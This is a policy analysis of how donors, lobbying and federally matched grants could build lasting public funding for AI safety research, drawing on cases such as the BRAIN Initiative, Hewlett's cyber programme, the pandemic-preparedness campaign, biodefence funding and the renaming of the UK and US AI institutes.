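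Foundations can also support charities that lobby. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* describes a charity that tells a foundation it does a little lobbying on state mental health law. The foundation may still give it a general grant, even if the charity later spends some of the money on lobbying, because the foundation didn't earmark any of it for lobbying. A foundation can also fund a specific project that includes lobbying, as long as the grant is no larger than the project's non-lobbying budget.

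### How much a charity may spend

Most charities can choose to have their lobbying judged by a formula, called the 501(h) election after its section of the tax code. The limit depends on what the charity spends on its mission, which excludes investment management, unrelated businesses and some fundraising, as the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election* explains. For a charity that spends $10 million a year, the sum works out like this:

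| Part of the charity's spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $8.5 million | 5% | $425,000 |
| **Total: $10 million** | | **$650,000** |

Of the $650,000 the charity may spend on lobbying, up to a quarter, or $162,500, can go to grassroots lobbying, according to the consultancy MultiState. The charity could instead spend the full amount on direct lobbying.

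The formula's limit on lobbying spending stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year overall. A university that spends ten times as much has the same limit, so large institutions have less reason to choose the formula. Those that don't choose it must keep lobbying from becoming a "substantial part" of their activities, a threshold the law doesn't define numerically. Under the formula, a charity that exceeds its limit in one year pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and a charity that does so persistently over four years can lose its tax exemption, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*.

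These limits allow a serious campaign, since $650,000 would pay for several lobbyists. But about 30 charities would each have to spend the legal maximum to match the recent rate of lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

### Kavli and the BRAIN Initiative

The BRAIN Initiative, a federal programme to develop tools for recording and controlling brain activity, grew out of a meeting that foundations paid for. In September 2011, four foundations, including the Kavli Foundation, which supports basic science, gathered about 25 neuroscientists and nanoscientists at an English country house. In the last session, Rafael Yuste, a Columbia University neuroscientist, proposed recording every signal from every neuron in a brain circuit. In *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative*, Yuste (2017) recalls colleagues objecting that this was impossible, would cost too much or would produce more data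 than they could handle. He and four others drafted a proposal that evening.

Miyoung Chun of the Kavli Foundation advised the scientists to send their proposal to the White House science office. Thomas Kalil, who had helped start the nanotechnology initiative a decade earlier, worked there, and comments came back the same day. Kavli then sponsored workshops for more than 100 experts, while the scientists took increasingly detailed plans to officials. *Catalyzing public-private partnerships*, by Kavli's Freeman (2016), includes a timeline that shows the workshops and government meetings running side by side until President Obama announced the project in early 2013.

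The Kavli Foundation's *Unlocking the Mysteries of Human Brain* mentions almost a dozen meetings and scores of teleconferences, a method that probably cost a few million dollars at most. When the BRAIN Initiative launched, Kavli also promised about $4 million a year for ten years. By fiscal 2023, NIH's part of the initiative had a budget of $680 million.

Kavli deserves only part of the credit. Kalil was looking for ambitious projects, Europe was preparing a large brain project of its own, and new microscopes and genetic tools had made the idea more plausible. But Yuste had made a similar proposal to science officials in January 2008 without this kind of help, and it "went nowhere". The comparison is imperfect because both the technology and the president had changed by 2011, but it suggests that a good idea wasn't enough.

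Kavli tried the method again with microbiome research. It held its first symposium on the subject in December 2014, and the White House announced a National Microbiome Initiative in May 2016. The approach had gained a president's attention quickly, but Obama left office eight months later, and the initiative never acquired a budget line like BRAIN's.

### How guaranteed money displaced annual money

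BRAIN looked secure for a few years. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress promised it about $1.5 billion over ten years, on top of the base funding it gave NIH's institutes for BRAIN each year. By 2017 the wider initiative was supporting more than 400 laboratories, which all had a reason to defend it.

The table uses figures from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and, for 2026, the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

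| Fiscal year | Base funding, $ million | Cures Act, $ million | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

In 2023 the Cures Act payment rose by $298 million and Congress cut base funding by $238 million, so researchers gained only $60 million. The payments then fell as scheduled in the 2016 law, but Congress didn't restore the base. The programme lost 53 per cent of its budget in two years. The full-year stopgap for 2025 kept most of NIH at its 2024 level but let the scheduled drop go ahead (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

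BRAIN's supporters still have some influence. The Society for Neuroscience's *September 2025* (2025) reports that the House's 2026 bill would have left the initiative with $195 million, no more than the Cures Act payment. The final law provided more than twice that amount.

The Cures Act money has run out. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million for fiscal 2027, the same as the 2022 base. The House committee's bill has no Cures Act money, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Summary*. But the figures in COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) show no cut to any NIH institute, so the institutes could keep funding BRAIN by spending less on other work. The Senate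 Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 16 November, and Congress had not settled the funding by early December.

Some foundation staff stayed involved in the BRAIN Initiative long after its launch. Caroline Montojo helped set up the BRAIN Initiative Alliance, which promotes the programme, and was still publicly arguing for federal funding in September 2026 as head of the Dana Foundation (Montojo, *From Discovery to Hope*, 2026). Such sustained advocacy costs little and is most useful when a programme looks safe.

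### Hewlett and cybersecurity policy

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation spent far more and sought influence less directly. From 2014 to 2023, its Cyber Initiative spent $163.6 million building a field of experts who understood both computer security and public policy. That is about $16 million a year, more than Congress gives CAISI.

Hewlett started by giving $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Later it gave larger and more flexible grants to a few think tanks, trained journalists to cover the subject, and gave $5 million to $6 million each to four colleges that serve minority students. It made 344 grants in all. It defined the field broadly enough to include privacy, encryption and net neutrality, so that existing experts could see themselves as part of it.

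Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), which Hewlett commissioned, found larger university programmes, more graduates and better-informed reporting. Its findings on policymakers' understanding were less certain. Demand for the graduates was still low, and it was unclear whether the think tanks could survive without Hewlett. Some interviewees thought the foundation's large early grants had discouraged other funders, who saw no need for their own money. These interviewees suggested Hewlett should have approached those funders as partners from the beginning.

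The evaluators relied on documents, survey data and interviews, mostly with people who had worked for Hewlett, received its money or funded similar work. They had no comparison group. Their findings are reasonable evidence that grantees found the support useful, but weak evidence of how the field would have looked without it. The decade also included the hack of Sony Pictures, Russian interference in the 2016 election and the ransomware attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline, any of which would have created work for cybersecurity experts even without the grants. The Hewlett Foundation's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* concludes that its grants both generated interest in the field and benefited from it.

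Hewlett's $160 million programme shows that a foundation can create experts without creating anyone whose job is to defend a research budget. A graduate in cyber policy may work for a ministry, a bank or a software company, and only some of those employers care how much Congress gives to research. Hewlett wasn't trying to win a particular appropriation, so the lack of one doesn't make the programme a failure.

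### The campaign for pandemic money

Guarding Against Pandemics was set up as a social welfare organisation so that it could lobby freely, which a foundation can't do. Gabe Bankman-Fried, a former congressional aide, ran it, and most of its money came from his brother Sam, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to the Washington Post, the brothers put at least $70 million into pandemic prevention between October 2021 and November 2022, but that total included research grants and campaign donations as well as lobbying.

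The timing looked ideal because Covid-19 had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, the president wanted the money, and his party controlled both houses of Congress. The amounts below are approximate.

| Date | Proposal or law | Pandemic preparedness, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | President Biden's infrastructure plan | 30 |
| September 2021 | White House plan for the next seven to ten years | 65, with at least 15 to start |
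| November 2021 | Build Back Better bill, as the House passed it | 10, including general public health |
| March 2022 | President's budget request, over five years | 88 |
| August 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act, the much smaller bill that became law | 0 |

Electoral efforts also went badly. In May 2022 a super PAC funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, who had worked on pandemic prevention, in a Democratic primary in Oregon. The spending became an issue in the race, and Flynn lost heavily. Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed that November, and these efforts lost their main source of funds. A jury later convicted him of fraud.

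Bad lobbying probably doesn't explain why Congress didn't approve the billions proposed for pandemic preparedness. Build Back Better failed in the Senate because Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat whose vote the party needed, rejected the whole bill. By 2022 Congress was refusing even to pay for more Covid vaccines and treatments, and many Republicans wanted to know what had happened to earlier relief money. The campaign may have kept some preparedness money in the House bill for longer, but that can't be checked. In December 2022 Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness, but didn't provide anything close to the proposed funding.

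The campaign's dependence on one donor can fairly be blamed on its design. Many companies, doctors and public health groups wanted preparedness money, but the best-funded organisation working on it full-time lost its income within days. A future campaign for AI safety research could face the same problem even with an honest donor, if that donor's fortune came from a single AI company.

### Older fields, and attempts that left no record

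Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, looked at a longer stretch of history in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). His cases included bioethics, geriatrics, the conservative legal movement, cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology. He found that philanthropists had sometimes done a lot to expand young fields, by obvious means such as funding research, conferences and new university centres.

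A field can grow without getting public money, and when the money comes, it may not go to the people who first asked for it. Eric Drexler and his supporters made nanotechnology famous in the 1980s with the idea of machines that build things atom by atom. Most of the money from the later federal initiative went to chemists, physicists and materials scientists, many of whom thought Drexler's plans wouldn't work. Muehlhauser also describes how supporters of cryonics antagonised scientists in neighbouring fields whose help they needed.

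Geriatrics had better relations with neighbouring fields and decades of generous foundation support, yet the number of certified American geriatricians fell from about 10,000 in 2000 to about 7,000 two decades later. Other specialties pay better, and AI safety research in universities has a similar problem because AI companies can pay researchers more than any grant can.

All of this evidence probably makes philanthropy look more effective than it is, because failed attempts leave few records. Foundations like to publish their successes, and scientists who won a president's support write memoirs about it. Suppose that 100 foundations try to start a public research programme and ten succeed. If eight of the ten that succeed publish an account, but only nine of the 90 that fail do, a reader will find 17 cases and conclude that nearly half of such attempts work.

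Failures that leave a record tend to be unusual in some other way. Former astronauts backed B612's private asteroid telescope, and reporters investigated the pandemic campaign because its donor was accused of a huge fraud. Yuste's failed 2008 proposal would probably be forgotten if he hadn't succeeded three years later.

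## How philanthropy could build support for AI safety research

The Kavli Foundation probably spent only a few million dollars helping to start the BRAIN Initiative. AI safety's largest donor, Coefficient Giving (known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy), has far more to spend. It mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

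### What donors pay for now

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about 32 times NIST's figure for CAISI's budget that year. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be untrustworthy, is due to get more than $70 million over two years.

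These sums make the amount of money a weaker argument for public funding. If Congress raised CAISI's budget to $100 million, the increase would be less than a tenth of what this donor expects to commit in 2026. The better arguments are that government testers can use classified information and that a public programme doesn't depend on one family's fortune. Public agencies could also help with a shortage of staff time, which Coefficient Giving describes as the main limit on its work. The NSF already has people who organise reviews of research proposals.

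Donors spend much less on the groups that deal with Congress.

| Organisation | What it does | Money on public record |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Lobbies on AI, including NIST's budget | Revenue of $0.5 million in fiscal 2023, later about $5.2 million |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbies on AI chips, misuse and international cooperation | $310,000 spent on lobbying in 2025 |
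| Institute for Progress | Think tank on science and technology policy | Its lobbying arm, IFP Action, had revenue of $1.5 million |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Places technology experts in government and think tanks | Revenue of $13.1 million |

The revenue figures come from the tax-filing databases Cause IQ, Lucidodata (*Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd*) and Granted AI (*Horizon Institute For Public Service*). Filings appear late, so some of these groups are probably larger now. Public First Action, the non-profit arm of the Public First campaign network, had raised $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

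The same donor has supported at least three of the four organisations in the table. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon for 2022 to 2024, of which $11.8 million came from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave Americans for Responsible Innovation $3 million in 2024. It was also an early supporter of the Institute for Progress, whose co-founder Caleb Watney now runs Coefficient Giving's American AI policy grants (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026).

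Advocacy money can also achieve little for reasons outside advocates' control. According to Robusto's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, the Senate Appropriations Committee had agreed to NIST's full request for fiscal 2025, including the extra AI money that Americans for Responsible Innovation and others sought, while the House proposed $83.5 million less for NIST. Congress then passed its full-year stopgap, and the committee's support had no effect.

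### How the Center for AI Policy ran out of money

The Center for AI Policy lobbied for laws that would require outside audits of the most advanced AI systems. It had ten staff and needed about $1.6 million a year. In May 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that it had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month. Some donors had written six-figure cheques in 2024 after a half-hour call, but Open Philanthropy and several other funders turned the group down in 2025. It closed soon afterwards.

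The group's staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in about two years, and three offices had accepted the staff's changes to draft bills. None of those bills became law. The group had also hired too quickly and lost two founding members early, so donors may have been judging this organisation rather than advocacy in general.

Green-Lowe blamed the wider field's priorities. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimates that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and argues that advocates should outnumber researchers because good ideas don't spread through Congress by themselves. He counted policy researchers, not scientists who study AI models. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it could still be right.

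A staffing ratio doesn't measure what another dollar would achieve, since one lobbyist can present the work of many researchers. Legislators already have proposals for CAISI's budget ranging from $10 million to $100 million a year, so Green-Lowe is right that another policy paper would probably add little. But most members of Congress lack an employer in their state or district who cares about the funding, and another lobbyist in Washington wouldn't give them one.

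Green-Lowe's own group put little effort into research budgets. It supported more money for NIST, but he thought such popular measures would pass once Congress turned its attention to AI. Congress has since given AI a great deal of attention, but CAISI's funding ceiling is still $10 million.

### A programme that donors and the NSF shared

Donors have already tried funding safety research through the government. In February 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF), Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures invited researchers to apply for $20 million over two years (NSF, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Learning-enabled systems, such as self-driving cars and chatbots, have parts that learn from data.

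The rules dealt with two problems that a future programme would face. They excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system more accurate, which made it harder to relabel ordinary AI research as safety research. They also limited the donors' influence by barring their employees from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators, and the NSF used its normal scientific review.

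Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. If the donors gave nothing more, taxpayers were to provide $15 million, or three dollars for every dollar donated. The donors can't claim that all $15 million was new public money, though, because the NSF might have spent it on AI research anyway, and some of that research might have concerned safety.

The first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects at 15 institutions in 13 states, according to NSF. Two of the states, Nebraska and South Carolina, were eligible for EPSCoR, the programme for states that win few federal grants. That is a much wider spread than usual for the field, which is concentrated around San Francisco Bay. But most of the projects concerned things like vehicles, robots and power grids, and only two were clearly about generative AI. Safety researchers are easier to find in states like Nebraska when the subject is defined this broadly.

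A second round funded projects at Purdue and Georgia Tech that run from October 2024 to September 2027, according to CPS-VO, an online network for researchers who combine computing with physical machines. The NSF has since archived the call for proposals, which had only two deadlines, and doesn't appear to have continued the programme with its own money.

The programme also doesn't seem to have created an active constituency. Of the 15 institutions in the first round, only Berkeley was among the signers of the April 2026 letter about CAISI's budget. The others had little reason to sign, since their money came from the NSF. A fairer test is beginning now that the first awards are running out. Augusta University's $270,913 award for *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, for example, is listed as ending on 30 November 2026. If the universities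 let such grants expire without asking their representatives to fund a successor, the programme will have paid for research without creating supporters.

The government now has a related programme, AI Forge, which NSF and DARPA announced in June 2026 and run with CAISI's help. It will pay university teams to study how to understand AI systems, keep control of them and protect them from attack. The first two topics are closer to the problems of advanced models than most of the earlier projects were. The idea came from the administration's 2025 AI plan (DARPA, 2026). The agencies chose 15 research challenges after a workshop with eight leading AI companies and defence and intelligence officials.

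The government was willing to pay for this kind of research, but for national security reasons, and there is no sign that the donors' programme persuaded it. AI Forge projects are expected to receive $750,000 to $3 million for up to a year, according to Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026), and a university would hesitate to hire a permanent professor on a one-year grant.

### A programme in five steps

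Suppose donors spent $10 million a year for five years on building support for public funding. The table shows one illustrative way to divide the $50 million.

| Step | Cost, $ million | How it should build support | What would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. University centres in ten states | 25 | Gives more legislators a local employer with a stake | After two years, no host university includes AI safety in its own requests to Congress |
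| 2. A ranked research agenda | 3 | Lets experts ask for the same things | Scientific societies won't endorse it, or researchers attack it in public |
| 3. Matched grants | 12 | Gets an agency and its grantees used to the programme | The agency won't match the money, or stops when the donors do |
| 4. Separate advocacy groups on the left and right | 8 | Gives members of both parties a reason to ask for funding | After two budget rounds, requests come from only one party |
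| 5. Early results | 2 | Gives legislators something to show voters | No legislator mentions one at a hearing or at home |

The centres come first because a university needs time to hire people and become known for the subject. Each would get $500,000 a year, enough for a small group. Among strong departments, donors should favour those in states where the field is weak, including some states eligible for EPSCoR. Choosing a weak department because its senator is an appropriator would confirm critics' worst suspicions. Public money could later fund larger centres. One model for sharing the cost is the NSF's partnership with Capital One and Intel, which the NSF says put together $100 million for five AI institutes and a central hub.

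Researchers at these centres could then help rank the field's needs, as astronomers do, and estimate what $20 million, $50 million or $100 million a year would buy. The list would carry more weight if people who disagree about AI's dangers endorsed it. Schmidt Sciences already funds both Yoshua Bengio, who warns that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such forecasts.

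Matched grants should include a schedule for the donors' exit from the start. For example, donors might pay half the cost in the first year, a quarter in the third and nothing by the sixth. Otherwise an agency could use the gift to replace its own spending, much as Congress cut BRAIN's annual funding when the guaranteed money rose. Companies could also contribute, as OpenAI did when it gave $7.5 million to Britain's Alignment Project. The agency would then have to keep any company from choosing the research on its own products.

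The advocacy groups should request the same amount of public funding but differ on nearly everything else. A conservative group might talk about Chinese models and dependable weapons, and a progressive one about fraud and children's use of chatbots. Foundations would have to follow the limits on lobbying grants, so individual donors might pay for most of this work.

Some projects could produce results in the first year, before the advocacy groups are ready. A centre might test whether a chatbot's safeguards weaken after hundreds of messages and report the result to parents and schools in its state. Like the Post Office's first rural deliveries, these projects should be small, quick and easy to notice. They shouldn't promise that AI will soon be safe, because similar promises by cancer campaigners did not hold up.

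If two or more of the failures in the table occurred within two years, donors could stop after spending about $20 million. Without such a rule, they might keep paying for centres that do good research but have no effect on public budgets.

### Would it be worth $50 million?

Suppose the programme is meant to raise a $10 million public budget line to $100 million, a gain of $90 million a year. The donors break even when

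*increase in the chance of success × $90 million × years the gain lasts × value of a public dollar = $50 million.*

A public dollar is worth 1 if it achieves as much as a dollar the donors would otherwise have given directly to research, and 0.5 if it achieves half as much. The gain over five years would be $450 million, so the programme would have to raise the chance of success by 50 ÷ 450, or about 11 percentage points.

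| How long the larger line lasts | Public dollar achieves as much | Public dollar achieves half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 28 points | 56 points |
| 5 years | 11 points | 22 points |
| 10 years | 6 points | 11 points |

Donors should count only the increase that the programme causes. If there were already a 20 per cent chance that Congress would provide $100 million, the programme would have to raise that to 31 per cent. The administration's request for a larger CAISI and Obernolte's $100 million amendment make success more likely, but some of the money might be approved without the donors' help.

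Timing could matter more than any of this. Donors who start in 2027 might not see the larger budget until 2032, and Coefficient Giving is planning for the possibility that AI transforms the world within the next few years. If each year of delay made safety research 15 per cent less valuable, a five-year delay would raise the break-even point from 11 to 25 points. A donor who expects the decisive period to end before 2030 would probably do better to fund research directly.

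However, the calculation counts the whole $50 million as the cost of persuasion, although $37 million of it would fund research centres and research grants. If that research were half as valuable as the donors' usual grants, the cost of persuasion would be about $31.5 million and the break-even point would fall to 7 points.

An increase of 11 points seems plausible for a programme with a sympathetic White House and sponsors in both parties, but 22 is harder to believe. There is no good record of similar attempts to test either figure against. Kavli's success with BRAIN and the pandemic campaign's failure are only two cases, and both depended heavily on events.

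### The backlash against donors

In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon was using money from Open Philanthropy and other donors to pay fellows in congressional offices that worked on AI policy. Critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from existing harms, such as discrimination, to speculative catastrophes. They also suspected that the resulting rules would protect the leading AI companies from competitors.

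Outside organisations have paid for scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s, and members choose which fellows to accept. AI fellowships give offices expertise that few could otherwise afford. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertises placements of up to two years and a network of more than 100 fellows and alumni. But an office without its own expert can't easily tell when a fellow's advice reflects a donor's priorities. Publishing each fellow's source of funding and having several funders with different views would help.

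In December 2023, leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research through the new AI Safety Institute. They asked how NIST would choose its partners, and complained that AI safety researchers often cited one another's work without enough outside scrutiny. Press reports named RAND, a think tank that had received money from Open Philanthropy, as a likely partner.

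This was a reasonable complaint about process, and open competition is a good answer to it. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme had published rules, scientific review and a ban on donors' staff. The letter's signers also didn't necessarily oppose the institute. Zoe Lofgren, who signed it, was ready in 2026 to support $100 million a year for the institute.

In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht argues that the safety movement "lacks genuine breadth" because a handful of advocacy groups have committed to similar tactics. Employees of AI companies are about to become rich as those companies go public, and he expects many of them to spend money on politics. If that money all goes through the same few groups, opponents can raise money against an easily recognised target, and politicians may avoid the subject. He wants many separate groups that can speak to different parts of both parties, even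 if they sometimes fight one another.

Leicht also gives the case for funding a single coalition. Democrats are likely to lead any effort to regulate technology and can't easily defy unions and child-safety groups, so donors might do better to back the alliance that already includes both. He replies that extra money soon stops helping a group that already has enough to make its case.

His argument is stronger for research budgets than for regulation. Unions and parents' groups may refuse to give up state laws in exchange for federal safety rules, but they don't have to give up anything for CAISI to get more money. Conservatives can support the same budget without joining a coalition with those groups. Too many groups could still confuse appropriators by asking for different things, so the ranked agenda should come before the new advocacy groups.

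The backlash probably threatens the field's reputation more than it threatens CAISI's existing funding. Even if the five-step programme raised the risk that Congress would abolish the $10 million line for five years by 10 percentage points, the break-even point would rise only from 11 to 12 points. But universities and scientific societies might refuse to work with a field they saw as one donor's project, and the programme couldn't succeed without them.

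Creating more organisations won't solve that problem if the same person pays for all of them. Employees of AI companies could become new donors, but many of them would own shares in the companies that CAISI tests. Each advocacy group could publish a list of its donors and accept no more than a third of its budget from any one donor. A group that couldn't raise the rest elsewhere would learn that its support was limited.

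## How supporters change the research they fund

A rich donor isn't the only supporter who can pull a research field towards particular interests. Senators, generals, companies and patients' groups also pay for what they value, which is the basis of an argument against building a constituency at all:

1. Organised supporters defend the parts of a field that they care about.
2. Those parts keep their money when budgets are tight, and other parts lose theirs.
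3. Researchers move to where the money is.
4. So the field ends up studying what its supporters want, which may not be what matters most.

Supporters can do harm in two other ways. If most of them belong to one party, the other party may come to see the research as its opponents' project. People who benefit from a programme will also defend it even when it achieves little. EPSCoR, for example, has kept its funding although the eligible states' combined share of federal grants has hardly changed.

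### Biodefence after 2001

Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, killing five people. Congress and the White House responded by greatly increasing funding for research on germs that terrorists might use. Most of NIH's share went to its National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). The table uses figures from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005).

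| Fiscal year | NIAID biodefence, $ million | NIAID's other research, $ million | Biodefence's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 2% |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 8% |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 32% |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 39% |

In March 2005, 758 microbiologists protested to NIH's director in *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues). The letter compared grants awarded from 1996 to 2000 with those awarded from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned the main bioweapons agents had risen from 33 to 497. Grants for model microorganisms, which scientists study to learn how cells work, had fallen 41 per cent, from 490 to 289, and grants for other disease-causing microbes had fallen 27 per cent. According to UCSF (2005), the signers said this diverted money from work that mattered more to public health, such as research on tuberculosis.

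NIAID replied that the signers had compared five years with four years and four months. That is a fair complaint, but the shorter period explains only part of the fall. If grants had continued at the same rate for the missing eight months, grants for model organisms would still have fallen by about 32 per cent and grants for other pathogens by about 16 per cent.

More seriously, the signers had counted grants from only four review panels, while 30 were handling work on bacterial physiology by 2004. NIAID found that grants in this area had risen across all the panels. But its count seems to include work on biodefence agents, so it can't show whether research on model organisms shrank.

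NIAID's budget figures are better evidence. Its spending on research other than biodefence grew by 52 per cent between 2000 and 2005, about as fast as the rest of NIH, and its spending on tuberculosis research more than doubled by 2004, partly with biodefence money. So the claim that biodefence took money from all other research looks wrong. But biodefence received 64 per cent of the growth in the institute's budget, and the number of other research grants fell from 3,478 in 2003 to about 3,280 in 2005, which NIAID blamed on the rising cost of each grant. The field's topics had certainly shifted, even though most of the older work kept its funding.

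There is little sign that biodefence money protected weak proposals. In 2004, NIAID funded 25.9 per cent of biodefence applications and 23.5 per cent of others. However, the two groups of applicants may have differed, so these rates don't prove that the funded proposals were equally good.

The protest doesn't seem to have changed much. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 scientists on NIH's staff also criticised its priorities, and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers of both letters. Two years later the protest's main organiser, Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, said that what they had written was still true, according to OpEdNews.

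### Climate research and party control

Climate research once had support from both parties. The Senate voted 100 to 0 for the 1990 law that mandated the federal climate research programme, and President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed it. By 2020, 78 per cent of Democrats and 21 per cent of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress. The research had strengthened the case for limits on fossil fuels, which would impose large costs on some companies and states. Environmental groups, its keenest supporters, were also increasingly allied with Democrats.

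Party control has affected what politicians propose for climate research more than what Congress provides. For fiscal 2016, President Obama requested about $1.95 billion for NASA's Earth science budget, which pays for many climate satellites. House Republicans proposed $1.68 billion, and the final law provided $1.92 billion. For fiscal 2018, President Trump requested $1.75 billion, but Congress, which his own party controlled, again provided $1.92 billion. When he tried to halve the budget for fiscal 2026, Congress refused most of the cut.

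These satellites also serve farmers, forecasters and the armed forces, so they have more defenders than most climate research. A smaller NASA programme, the Carbon Monitoring System, cost about $10 million a year, the same as CAISI's ceiling. The 2018 spending law protected several satellite missions by name but didn't mention this programme, and the administration ended it. Congress restored the money the following year, after the press reported the closure. In 2025 the administration also dismissed the several hundred people writing the next national climate assessment, which didn't require a vote in Congress.

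Partisan hostility can spread to unrelated work. The administration defended its proposed $993 million cut to NIST for fiscal 2027 partly by accusing the agency of "a radical climate agenda", according to MeriTalk. But two-thirds of the cut would come from removing earmarks, and more than half of the rest from ending the manufacturing programme.

AI safety research has not divided the parties this sharply, and CAISI's main bill has sponsors from both. But if one party comes to see the research's results mainly as arguments for regulation, the research could draw the same opponents as climate science.

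### What changed when the AI institutes changed their names

In November 2023, the UK government gave its new AI Safety Institute four subjects to test: dangerous uses such as cybercrime and weapons, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and the risk that people might lose control of a model. Effects on society included bias, discrimination, privacy and harm to democracy.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a Commons committee that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also insisted that it keep studying dangers from the models themselves.

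The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security "from the start" (Fortune, 2025). That is true of most of its work, but its founding plan explicitly included discrimination. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was among the experts who objected to the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle pointed to other government work on bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, but that competition offered only about £400,000 when it opened in 2023, less than 1 per cent of the institute's yearly budget.

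The American institute's aims changed more. In 2023 the Commerce Department wanted it to develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content and help researchers address AI's "known impacts" as well as new risks. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it sought from the institute's outside partners and added a request to reduce "ideological bias".

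The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced CAISI's new name and duties that June. CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems and help resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

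Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the center as having the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie was right about tests for weapons and cyberattacks, which continued, but nearly all the other new duties fit Carvao's description better.

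The 2027 budget request goes further in the same direction, justifying CAISI's increase by America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" and singling out Chinese models for analysis. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* allots only about $0.8 million of the $16 million increase for new work to grants and $3.0 million to research contracts. The only performance measure is the number of rapid testing reports on advanced models that CAISI publishes. That number would rise from four to eight in 2027 with the extra money, and reach 12 a year by 2029. A manager with that target has good reason to put staff on quick tests instead of a three-year study of how models deceive people.

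The table compares the subjects each government now names. Its sources are the AI Security Institute's list of research areas, Kyle's letter, CAISI's 2025 duties and CAISI's 2027 request.

| Question | Britain's institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons? | Named | Named |
| Do foreign models have hidden faults? | Tests models from any country | Named, with an emphasis on China |
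| Can people keep control of advanced models? | Named, with separate work on alignment | Not named |
| Can AI manipulate people? | Named | Only as foreign influence |
| Does AI discriminate? | Dropped in 2025 | Not named |
| Does AI help with fraud or child abuse? | Named | Not named |

A research question that is no longer explicitly named may still get some funding, because CAISI's staff can study control while testing models for other reasons. But managers can quietly drop that work.

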